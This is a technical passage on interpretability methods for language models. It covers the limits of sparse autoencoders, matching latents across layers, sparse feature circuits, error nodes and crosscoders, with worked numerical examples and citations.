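Researchers can test whether a model uses some structure by changing the activations and watching the output. In the parabola example, moving the point (2, 4) to (2, 5) raises the output $2x + 3y$ from 16 to 19. The same step would raise the output by 3 anywhere else in the plane, so leaving the parabola has no special effect. For a latent in a language model, the equivalent test is steering (adding the latent's direction to the stream) or ablation (removing it). The experiments on the Golden Gate Bridge and scam-email latents in Claude 3 Sonnet provide evidence of this kind. One reader of the Apollo post added that a reliable test would also help researchers search for better methods, since they could keep the methods whose features pass.

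According to the post, interventions give some signal, but not enough. Judging the result requires knowing what the correct behaviour after the intervention would be, and a direction that is only close to a true feature will pass nearly as well as the feature itself. If a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the direction a later layer reads, adding 10 units along the latent changes what that layer reads by 9.

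A steering test can also fail for a direction that reads a feature accurately. Suppose the activation is $f_1 (1, 0) + f_2 (0.6, 0.8)$, so the two features' directions overlap. The vector (1, −0.75) reads $f_1$ exactly, because its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is zero. But adding (1, −0.75) to the activation raises $f_1$ by 1.56 and lowers $f_2$ by 0.94. Raising $f_1$ alone requires adding (1, 0). An SAE has encoder vectors for reading and separate decoder vectors for writing, so steering with the decoder vector avoids at least the most obvious form of this mistake.

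Some intervention tests are also easy to pass. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the SAEs mentioned earlier, whose directions had to stay near random starting values, on RAVEL, a benchmark that uses facts such as "Paris is in France". A researcher replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and the edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The constrained SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72. Even SAEs whose directions were random and fixed scored around 0.6.

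The constrained SAEs are less random than they sound. Their directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting values, which leaves room for a similarity of 0.6 with some other direction that training favours. The completely fixed directions are a stricter baseline and did noticeably worse, but their score of 0.6 is still high for random directions. The benchmark trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, and the SAE has 73,728 latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so training can probably find a combination that works in almost any large dictionary. A test that clamps one latent, chosen in advance for what it seems to represent, is harder to pass by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations and don't conclude that SAEs themselves have failed.

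### A curve cut into pieces

In the post's second case, the model uses the structure that the SAE finds but divides it differently. A continuously varying quantity traces a curve through ten dimensions of the activation space. An SAE with 500 latents can approximate the curve by giving each latent a short segment. The model uses only 100 directions for the same curve, which are coarser than the SAE's latents over most of its length and much finer in a few places that matter. The post reports that SAEs on the input to GPT-2's first layer learn a set of segment latents for a token's position in the text.

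For example, suppose there are 1,000 positions and the SAE assigns two to each latent. The model might use one direction for each of the first 50 positions and another 50 directions for the other 950, or 19 positions per direction. The SAE then merges neighbouring positions that the model separates at the start, and it uses 475 latents for the other 950 positions, where the model uses only 50 directions. Shrinking the SAE to 100 latents would not fix this if it still divided the curve evenly, because each latent would cover ten positions, which is too coarse at the start and too fine later on.

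An SAE's training does not favour the model's division of the curve, because the loss depends only on how common each position is and how the curve bends there. Steering also does little to show whether the SAE's division matches the model's. Pushing the activation towards one of the SAE's segments will change the model's behaviour in roughly the right way even if the two differ, because the segment lies on a curve that the model uses.

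### Red squares and blue circles

In the third case, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Its later layers use colour and shape separately, so its features are blue, red, square and circle. An SAE with four latents could learn these features, or it could learn one latent for each combination of colour and shape. Each object would activate two of the feature latents (red and square, for example), giving an L0 of 2, but only one of the combination latents, giving an L0 of 1. Both sets reconstruct the activations perfectly, so a sparsity penalty favours the combination latents, which don't match the model's features.

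Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. Suppose $k$ colours and $k$ shapes are present at once, and a composed latent is active whenever both of its parts are. Then $k^2$ composed latents are active, compared with $2k$ factored ones.

| Colours and shapes present ($k$ of each) | Active composed latents ($k^2$) | Active factored latents ($2k$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |

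Dictionary size also matters, because a small SAE can't have a separate latent for every combination. For 100 colours and 100 shapes, the composed set needs 10,000 latents, while the factored set needs only 200.

None of these quantities depends on what later layers do. A different model with the same activations might have a neuron in its next layer that responds only to red squares, and that model would compute with the combination. According to the post's discussion, the representation the model uses need not be the one with the lowest L0. A researcher could see from the activations alone that the four objects can be factored into colour and shape, but not whether the model factors them.

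One reader thought this was hardly a problem, since the SAE has found the right underlying concepts and only arranged them differently, and it can be useful to study a computation at several levels of detail. Suppose a later neuron responds to red with a weight of 2. In the composed dictionary, "red square" and "red circle" each affect the neuron with a weight of 2, and the two blue latents have no effect. Both dictionaries predict the neuron's value correctly, but the causal graph for the composed one needs a line for each shape (two here, or ten if there are ten shapes), while the graph for the factored one needs only one.

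The authors replied that this defence would work equally well for the standard basis, meaning the raw coordinates of the activation vector. Every feature is a combination of those coordinates too, and they represent the activations with no error, which no SAE does. In principle, one could work out the model's features from the coordinates by studying what later layers do with them. But the authors consider finding those features the whole job of a decomposition, so in their view anyone who needs the later layers to finish it has accepted their point.

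The reader responded that raw coordinates are unreadable, and that knowing which concepts a model represents, even without knowing exactly how it arranges them, is much better than not knowing the concepts at all. This seems right, and it suggests that the harm done by composed latents, such as one for "red square", depends on what the SAE is used for. They are fine for learning that a model represents colour. They are worse for tracing a computation, because a simple rule about red appears as many separate rules. They can also mislead someone monitoring a model, since an alarm attached to the "red square" latent won't go off for a red circle. The same reader was often sceptical that SAEs do find a complete and readable set of concepts. If they don't, the defence is weaker.

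### Computing a square from straight lines

The last case is about by-products of the computation itself. An MLP often has to approximate a curved function by adding up several ReLUs, each of which is flat and then rises in a straight line. Three neurons are enough to compute $x^2$ exactly for $x$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3:

$$x^2 = \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 2)$$

| $x$ | $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x-2)$ | Weighted sum |
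|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 |

The output weights are (1, 2, 2), so a change to the three neurons' activations affects the output only if it has a component in that direction. At $x$ = 3 the activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Adding (2, −1, 0), which is perpendicular to (1, 2, 2), changes the activations to (5, 1, 1) but leaves the output at 5 + 2 + 2 = 9.

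None of the activation vectors points along (1, 2, 2). An SAE might learn latents near the three non-zero vectors, whose cosine similarities with (1, 2, 2) are 0.33, 0.60 and 0.80. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data varies most. If the four inputs are equally common, its first component accounts for 95% of the variance but is about 36 degrees away from (1, 2, 2). With output weights of (1, 1, 1), the same three neurons would produce the triangular numbers 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the activations alone don't determine which function the network computes.

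A researcher can look at the output weights in this small network, so the post extends the example to an MLP with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions in superposition. Each function needs ten neurons, so each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. The activations for one function occupy a ten-dimensional subspace in which perhaps one direction matters, and the 80,000 subspaces overlap. An SAE trained on the neurons' activations will find many directions within these subspaces, and most of these directions are by-products.

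These latents could look convincing because each would tend to be active on text that involves its function, so someone reading its top examples would see a theme, though not quite a clean one. The problem would appear only in the next layer, where the latents would seem to interact in very complicated ways. A reader replied that such latents are at least active when the model needs the function, and tentatively doubted that by-products overwhelm SAEs in practice. Neither side cited a count of such latents in a real model.

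The choice of site matters a lot here because the by-products are in the MLP's hidden neurons, and the output weights remove them. The residual stream receives the finished value of $x^2$ along one direction, so an SAE on the stream only has to deal with ordinary superposition. If several layers shared the work, though, the stream would also contain unfinished sums. With one of the three ReLUs in each of layers 5, 6 and 7, the stream after layer 6 would contain $\text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, which is 7 at $x = 3$ instead of 9.

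### How far the objection reaches

All four cases assume that an SAE finds a good description of the activations, but it may not. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The best design, TopK, recovered 43%. These activations were not part of any model's computation, so this failure is separate from the one Apollo Research describes, and an SAE could have both problems.

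"Activation space interpretability may be doomed" acknowledges that its argument is not conclusive and gives this as the reason for "may be" in the title. Its examples show how a single-layer method can go wrong, but not how often it does in trained language models. Some readers took the examples as reasons to correct and supplement SAEs, and still saw one layer's activations as the natural place to start. The post argues that a good decomposition very likely needs information about how the model uses its activations, for example from gradients or weights.

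Activations from more layers do not necessarily supply this information. Suppose the points on the ignored curve pass through a layer that only rotates the plane. The curve is then present both before and after the layer, so a dictionary trained on both sites can still use its latents to represent segments of it. The authors agree that basic multi-layer dictionaries have this weakness, though they think such methods are a step in the right direction. One reader suggested settling the matter by studying small, fully reverse-engineered models one layer at a time and comparing the results with the known computation.

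## Following features through separately trained dictionaries

The most direct reply to the objection is to train an SAE at every layer and then connect the dictionaries. If a latent at layer 10 and a latent at layer 11 represent the same persistent feature, a researcher can merge them. If one latent helps produce the other, as in a multi-step circuit, the researcher can record a causal link between them. Each SAE receives only its own layer's activations, so researchers have to find these connections in a second step, such as comparing the SAEs' weights or when their latents are active, or intervening on the model.

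### Matching latents between layers

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 500 at layer 10 has no special relation to latent 500 at layer 11. Because all layers share one vector space, the simplest way to pair latents is by direction. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) match a given latent to the one in another layer whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with its own. This requires only the SAEs' weights, and several latents can have the same match.

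Alternatively, one can run the model on text and pair latents that are active on the same tokens. This works even if a feature's direction changes from layer to layer, but it takes far more data, because most latents are rarely active. It can also pair two different features that tend to occur together.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, give every latent exactly one partner. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the permutation $\pi$ that brings the two dictionaries as close together as possible. In its simplest form, it minimises

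$$\sum_i \left\| d^{A}_i - d^{B}_{\pi(i)} \right\|^2$$

where $d^A_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ at layer A.

SAE Match rescales these directions before matching them, because vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth and the thresholds of latents in JumpReLU SAEs grow with them. It multiplies each direction by the latent's threshold and divides the latent's activation and threshold by the same number. For example, a latent with threshold 2, activation 6 and a direction of length 1 ends up with threshold 1, activation 3 and a direction of length 2. Its contribution to the reconstruction still has length 6, but the length of its direction now reflects the scale of its layer. This rescaling, called "folding", improved the matches.

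Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. A language model judged whether the written descriptions of matched latents meant the same thing. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first ten layers, but the share rose after that. When the researchers started from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity to matched latents in later layers faded gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. This is decent evidence that many features persist and that SAEs at several layers find them independently.

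The poor matches in early layers may come partly from the SAEs, whose L0 varied between 59 and 141 over the first five layers. SAEs with more similar L0 gave better results.

In a second test, the researchers skipped a layer. They encoded the stream at one layer, passed each latent's activation to its partner at the next layer, and decoded with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this hardly harmed the model's predictions. But passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked at least as well, so the test mostly confirms that neighbouring stream vectors are alike and gives little evidence about whether the individual pairs are right.

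One-to-one matching also can't represent features that merge or split. If separate latents for Paris and Rome at layer 10 are replaced by one latent for capital cities at layer 11, one of the two cities has to be matched with an unrelated latent. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't fit this scheme. Matching is also harder when layers are far apart. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compares several matching methods on pairs of layers as distant as the first and the last, and reports that existing methods are less accurate than its own across many layers.

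Randomness in SAE training would cause problems for even a perfect matching method. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. The average similarity between their latents fell as the dictionaries got larger and rose with longer training. If two SAEs trained on the same layer don't fully match, a layer 10 latent with no match at layer 11 may represent a feature that is still present at layer 11 but that the SAE there did not learn. Lindsey and colleagues also cite this randomness as a reason that merging per-layer latents afterwards is difficult in practice.

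### Links that directions do not reveal

Matching by direction suits persistent features, since a feature that a layer only carries along will often keep a similar direction. It is less suited to features that a layer computes from others. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how often it misses the links between computed features and the features they are computed from in Pythia-160M.

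They trained SAEs on the residual stream after layer 7, on the output of layer 8's MLP, and on the residual stream after layer 8. They looked for triples in which a latent from the first SAE and a latent from the second together predict a latent from the third. To test a triple, they removed the MLP latent's contribution from the stream and checked whether the third latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 passed. In 88% of these, neither of the first two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the third, so a search for similar directions would have missed them. With a cutoff of 0.4, the search would still have missed 62%.

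A high similarity was still a fairly good sign, since about 70% of the triples passed when the MLP latent and the target had a similarity of at least 0.7. Matching by direction did better in a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, where it missed 54% of the strong links at the 0.7 cutoff.

The 88% figure probably overstates how many important links are missing. A rare latent has a small standard deviation because it is zero almost everywhere. If a latent has the value 5 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.16, so a change of 0.32, or 6% of its active value, would count as strong. The test also measures the target with its encoder vector, while the similarity scores compare decoder directions, and the two can differ. Finally, the test stops at the SAE after layer 8, so it doesn't show whether later layers use the target latent.

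In a smaller experiment that did run part of the model, Droste and colleagues removed a latent from the residual stream before layer 8 and measured the effect on a latent in the MLP's output. Among the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 92% showed a strong effect. Single-layer latents can therefore represent the input and output of a computational step, but finding the step requires intervening on the model.

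### One dictionary for every layer

One way to avoid matching is to use the same dictionary at every layer. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) did this before SAEs became popular, using an older technique called non-negative sparse coding. As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, this was the first attempt to follow features across layers without choosing the features in advance. In this method, a feature counts as the same at two layers if it has the same direction at both.

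In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on residual stream vectors from every layer. They treated each layer's vector as a separate training example, so a model with 12 layers gives 12 examples per token. The SAE receives and reconstructs only one layer's vector at a time. It reconstructed the activations about as well as single-layer SAEs did.

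Lawson and colleagues expected that a latent would become active at some layer and stay active in later ones, as a persistent feature should. To check this, they measured how a latent's activity on one token is distributed over the layers. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the share at that layer is

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

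The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and grows as its activity spreads across layers. One can calculate it for each token separately or for all tokens pooled together. Two invented latents, each active on two tokens, show how the per-token and pooled variances can differ.

| Latent | Active on token 1 at | Active on token 2 at | Average variance for one token | Variance over both tokens |
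|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays active | layers 5–15 equally | layers 5–15 equally | 10 | 10 |
| Changes layer | layer 5 only | layer 15 only | 0 | 25 |

The real latents were much more like the second one. In Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a latent's variance for a single token was only about 1–10% of its pooled variance. Lawson and colleagues describe this as a difference of about two orders of magnitude, although 10% would be one. So most latents are active at many layers over a large body of text, but on any particular token each tends to be active at a single layer, which varies from token to token.

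Features may nonetheless last for more than one layer. If a feature's direction changes gradually with depth, a dictionary of fixed directions has to use one latent for it at layer 5 and a different one at layer 8. SAE Match can still pair two such latents, which may be why it found similar latents over about five layers. A feature could also stay in the residual stream but be left out of the SAE's code, because the SAE keeps only the 32 largest latents for each vector and later layers add other features that may have larger activations.

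Lawson and colleagues tested the idea that directions change between layers by using the tuned lens, a learned map that translates each layer's vectors into a form closer to the last layer's. Activity on single tokens then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained. They concluded that the drift of representations is a significant obstacle to finding meaningful units with SAEs. The problem may be milder in larger models, where residual stream vectors at neighbouring layers were more alike and latents were active at more layers.

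In *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups*, Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024) trained one SAE for each group of neighbouring layers in Pythia-160M. Reconstruction was only slightly worse than with a separate SAE for each layer, even when a single group contained every layer but the last. The shared SAEs also did about as well on three tasks that test whether a few latents are enough to recover the model's behaviour. Ghilardi and colleagues take this as evidence that adjacent layers share features. Adjacent layers probably do share many directions, but the multi-layer SAEs show that one dictionary can serve many layers even when its latents don't stay active from one layer to the next.

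### Training only on what is new

Separate SAEs spend much of their capacity on relearning what earlier layers have already put in the stream. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove part of this before training. They choose a few layers and fit an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) that predicts each chosen layer's activation from the one before. The later SAE then trains only on the difference between the actual activation and the prediction:

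$$r^{(m+1)} = h^{(m+1)} - \left( A_m h^{(m)} + c_m \right)$$

Suppose each activation is a single number instead of a vector. If the earlier activation is 3 and the map is $2h + 1$, the map predicts 7 for the later activation. If the later activation is actually 7.5, the SAE has to represent only the remaining 0.5. Applying the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the SAE's output rebuilds the full later activation.

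In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, these maps explained a large fraction of the variance in the later activations (a high $R^2$). In Gemma, $R^2$ fell as the layers got further apart. Much of what a single-layer SAE reconstructs can therefore be predicted linearly from activations several layers earlier.

On Pythia, the residualised SAEs (ReSAEs) explained 78–86% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. But ReSAE directions overlapped less, and the model predicted text better when ReSAEs replaced its activations at all four chosen layers, as long as each SAE received activations from an unmodified run. At the largest L0, 320, the loss rose from 2.26 to 2.40. When each SAE instead received activations that earlier replacements had already changed, ordinary SAEs did better at very low L0, and ReSAEs did better at 160 and 320. On Gemma, at an L0 of 160,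 ReSAEs did better in both settings. With altered inputs, they raised the loss by 0.74–1.09, which was roughly half as much as ordinary SAEs did but still a large increase.

Explained variance is thus a poor guide to what later layers use, which fits the distinction between features of the activations and features of the model. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because a ReSAE's reconstruction at the fourth chosen layer builds on the latents of all four SAEs. With 320 latents per SAE, it can use 1,280, while an ordinary SAE has only its own 320. On the benchmarks, ReSAEs were better at sparse probing (88% accuracy against 85% at the smallest L0) but usually worse at removing spurious correlations, one of the metrics Chanin advised against using.

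The affine map also doesn't distinguish information that a later layer kept from information it computed again. Suppose layer 12 computes a feature for whether a sentence is a question, and question words already present at layer 6 predict this well. The map will account for most of the new feature, even though layer 12 computed it. Like an SAE, the map is learned from activations alone, without the weights of the layers in between.

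### Circuits made of latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, connect per-layer latents by estimating their effects on the model's output. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. At each site, they write the activation as

$$x = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + \epsilon$$

where $z_i$ and $d_i$ are the latents' activations and directions, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Because they keep $\epsilon$, the model's output doesn't change, and they can treat each latent as a node in a graph of the computation. Each $\epsilon$ becomes an *error node*, a whole vector that affects later layers but has no interpretation. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance.

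To find out which nodes matter, Marks and colleagues use pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure $m$ of how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". They run the model on the first prompt, set one latent to the value it has on the second, and record the change in $m$. This change is the latent's indirect effect. Measuring it exactly takes a separate run for each latent, so they estimate it from the gradient:

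$$\text{IE} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\left(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

where $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{patch}}$ are the latent's values on the two prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every latent at once.

The estimate can fail when the effect isn't linear. Suppose $m = \text{ReLU}(a - 2)$ and the latent $a$ goes from 1 to 4. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 1 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore mostly use a slower version that averages the gradient over ten points between the two values. In this example, the gradient is 1 at seven of the points and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. A similar approximation gives the strength of the arrow from one node to another, and the circuit keeps only nodes and arrows above a threshold.

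The gradients pass through the later layers, so the circuit contains information that the SAEs' training left out. In the example of Ann's and Bob's ages, both models would still have one latent for each age. But in model B the two latents would have effects of equal size and opposite sign, showing that the model uses the difference. The latents would not be the model's own units, but a researcher could work out the computation from them.

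Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on subject–verb agreement. They replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value and calculated how much of the model's performance remained. They call this score faithfulness, although it measures only outputs, not whether the circuit's steps match the model's. Fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half.

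One of these circuits handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some latents detect the number of the main subject, and others detect the boundary of the relative clause. The model then moves the subject's number to the end of the clause, where further latents promote the right verb form. Single-layer latents describe this multi-step circuit well enough for a person to follow. However, the researchers limited the circuit to 86 nodes to keep it readable, and those nodes recovered only 21% of the performance.

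They also used latents to correct a classifier that was meant to recognise professions but was trained on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. After a person removed the latents that seemed irrelevant to the task, accuracy on balanced data rose from 62% to 88%. Many of the latents must therefore have been close to things the classifier used.

### Thirteen latents for three features

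Chains of per-layer latents also contain a lot of duplication. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream by layer $L$. The MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, perhaps through an AND operation, and all three features are still present at layer $L+4$.

With an SAE at each of the five layers, features 1 and 2 need five latents each. Feature 3 needs three more, at layers $L+2$, $L+3$ and $L+4$, for a total of 13. The graph has ten arrows that only connect a feature to itself at the next layer, plus two arrows for each of the two layers that compute feature 3. An ideal description would have three features and two arrows, from features 1 and 2 to feature 3.

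None of the 13 latents is wrong, and good matching could in principle merge the duplicates. But a missed match makes one feature look like two, and a wrong match joins unrelated features. The risk of these errors is a large part of the case for crosscoders, which learn one set of latents jointly for several layers and let a feature's direction change from layer to layer.

### What the error nodes contain

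Error nodes are the other drawback. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream errors from their circuits, performance collapsed, while removing the errors in MLP and attention outputs did less damage. Labelling more latents can't complete an explanation that depends on these errors.

Researchers later studied the error nodes for the same kind of sentence in Gemma 2 2B, with prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate". They first found that a circuit's average score can be misleading. The score took extreme values on prompts where the model's prediction was uncertain. Excluding those prompts lowered the average for a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on roughly half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

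The most important errors were at the last token, where they formed a chain through the middle layers towards a latent for plural subjects at layer 18. The researchers suspected that the errors contained unfinished pieces of the plural-subject feature, a case of cross-layer superposition.

To test this, they replaced the stream's errors at the last token with their average values at every layer except the last two. The model kept only 13% of its performance. They then restored selected latents to their values from an unmodified run. It took about 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 to bring performance back to roughly 75–85%, and restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 had little effect. If the errors only served to build the plural-subject latent, restoring that one latent should have repaired the model.

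Much of the errors' influence therefore passes through a fairly small group of latents about three-quarters of the way through the model. But the repair doesn't show what the errors contain, because it would work for anything that affects the output through those latents. The errors could contain complete features that the SAEs failed to learn, or remnants of older mechanisms that the model still uses. Replacing them could also do harm simply by giving later layers vectors unlike their usual inputs.

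The researchers thought it odd that a dozen SAEs in a row would miss the same features in such a common grammatical task. That is reasonable, but SAEs with the same training objective may well share a blind spot. For example, a feature that occupies several dimensions and has a small magnitude would take many latents to represent, and representing it would reduce the reconstruction error only slightly, so SAEs at every layer might leave it out.

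A crosscoder trained on these layers might have shown whether the errors contain pieces of the later latents. The researchers tried to train one, but many of its latents were dead and its reconstruction remained poor, so they could not test the hypothesis.

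## Learning one dictionary from many layers

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that reads and reconstructs activations from several layers at once, so researchers do not have to match latents across layers afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in October 2024, in a research note that they asked readers to treat like results from a lab meeting. They hoped it would help with features that several layers build together and features that persist across layers.

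### Encoder, decoders and loss

For one token, let $a^\ell$ be the activation vector at layer $\ell$. A crosscoder has an encoder matrix for each layer. It multiplies each activation by that layer's matrix, adds up the results, and applies one ReLU to the total:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Each layer also has its own decoder, which reconstructs that layer's activation from the shared latents:

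$$\hat{a}^{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, z + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

A latent therefore has one activation value but a separate direction for every layer. Unlike in the shared dictionaries of Yun and Lawson, a feature counts as the same at two layers if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction differs.

The loss adds up the squared errors at all layers and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \left\| a^{\ell} - \hat{a}^{\ell} \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_{\ell} \left\| W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i} \right\|$$

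The penalty on latent $i$ is its activation times the total length of its decoder vectors, so the penalty is larger if the latent writes to more layers.

In the earlier example of web addresses ($f$) and file paths ($g$), the MLP of layer 5 outputs $f + g$ and the MLP of layer 6 outputs $f - g$. A crosscoder trained on both outputs can learn one latent for $f$, with a decoder weight of 1 for each layer, and another for $g$, with decoder weights of 1 for layer 5 and −1 for layer 6.

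The same example also shows a weakness. If a string is both a web address and a file path, the outputs are 2 and 0. Each of the two latents adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty, for a total of $4\lambda$. A third latent for "both", which writes 2 to layer 5 and nothing to layer 6, would add only $2\lambda$. If such strings are common, training favours this third latent even if the model never treats "both" as a unit. So crosscoders have the same composition problem as single-layer SAEs, and they can also learn structure in the data that the model doesn't use.

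The penalty could also use the length of a latent's decoder vectors joined into one long vector, instead of the sum of their separate lengths. For a latent whose decoder vectors have length 1 at each of nine layers, the sum is 9, but the length of the joined vector is 3. With the sum, one latent over nine layers incurs the same penalty as nine latents with one layer each, so the penalty itself doesn't favor merging them. The crosscoder still gains from merging because it frees latents for other features. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. It makes the loss comparable to that of separate SAEs and is better suited to finding layer-specific features, although the joined length gives a better trade-off between error and L0 across the whole model.

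### What each latent can read

Researchers use three main versions of the crosscoder, which differ in the layers a latent can read and reconstruct.

| Variant | A latent reads | It reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all chosen layers | all chosen layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and later ones |
| Strictly causal | one layer | only activations that the model computes after the one it reads |

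In an acausal crosscoder, the activation at layer 20 can switch on a latent that helps reconstruct layer 5. This is fine for describing activations but not for explaining what caused them, because the model computes layer 5 first. A weakly causal crosscoder rules this out and can also shorten circuits. If a latent that reads layer 1 writes to every later layer, and a latent that reads layer 10 responds to what the first one writes there, a researcher can connect the two directly. Per-layer SAEs would need a chain of latents between them.

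Lindsey and colleagues warned that the resulting causal description probably differs from the model's own. The layers in between may have amplified the feature or moved it to another direction, and the single arrow does not show this. Cross-layer transcoders, a type of strictly causal crosscoder, predict MLP outputs. They cannot capture what attention layers compute, so attention has to be handled separately.

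### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

In their main experiment on layers, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual streams of all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They first rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers had a similar influence on the loss, and they gave both methods the same sparsity coefficient.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. But each of its latents has an encoder and a decoder vector for each of the 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

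The crosscoder's advantage was much clearer in the number of active latents needed to describe the whole model. For a given error, its L0 was far lower than the summed L0 of the 18 SAEs. Some of this gap comes from the counting method. If a token has 50 features that are all present at every layer, perfect SAEs would have a combined L0 of 900 and a perfect crosscoder would have an L0 of 50. The experiment is good evidence that layers contain a lot of redundant structure, but it doesn't show that layers build features together, because persistent features alone could produce that redundancy.

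Two designs that require less compute gave disappointing results. When Lindsey and colleagues limited each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed steadily with the width of the window, and no width gave an especially good trade-off. Weakly causal crosscoders were slightly more compute-efficient than acausal ones and slightly less so than SAEs, but they needed three to four times as many latents to perform as well as an acausal crosscoder.

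### Feature drift

The lengths of a latent's decoder vectors roughly indicate where its feature is present. For most latents in the 18-layer model, the vector was longest at one layer and shorter before and after it. Some latents dropped off suddenly, but many kept a substantial length across most or all layers. A gradual increase in length across layers is consistent with both cross-layer superposition and simple amplification, and Lindsey and colleagues thought circuit analysis would be the best way to tell the two apart.

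The latents' directions also changed substantially from layer to layer, even where the latents stayed strong, which the note calls feature drift. A latent's directions at different layers were still much more alike than chance would predict. One latent kept a fairly stable direction for as long as it was present, while another was present throughout the model but changed direction rapidly. This drift may be why multi-layer SAEs tend to use different latents at different depths.

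A smaller experiment suggests that some of the drift comes from MLPs. The researchers trained a crosscoder that read the stream just before an MLP and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, those present only in its output, and those present in both. For latents present in both, the two directions had a weak positive correlation on average. MLPs seem to pass on many features without any nonlinear change while moving them to a different direction.

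The latents present only in the output are presumably features that the MLP has just computed. Researchers can find what a new latent is computed from by taking the dot product of its encoder vector with the decoder vector of each latent present before the MLP, and weighting it by the earlier latent's activation. For example, a latent for words that indicate uniqueness had inputs active on particular words of this kind, such as "special" or "exceptional". A crosscoder can describe a step in a multi-step circuit, at least when researchers limit what its latents can read.

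The crosscoder itself can also cause apparent drift. Suppose a feature for French text has the direction (1, 0) at layer 5. At layer 10, the model uses it to compute a new feature, "the next word is probably French", with direction (0, 1), and the new feature is active whenever the old one is. The crosscoder can represent both features with one latent whose direction is (1, 0) at layer 5 and (1, 1) from layer 10 on. The cosine similarity between these directions is 0.71, which looks like drift, although the original feature's direction hasn't changed. The dictionary then represents a two-step circuit as one persistent feature. Barez and colleagues describe crosscoders as a way to distinguish features that persist from those that later computation modifies, but the decoder directions are not enough to distinguish them in a case like this.

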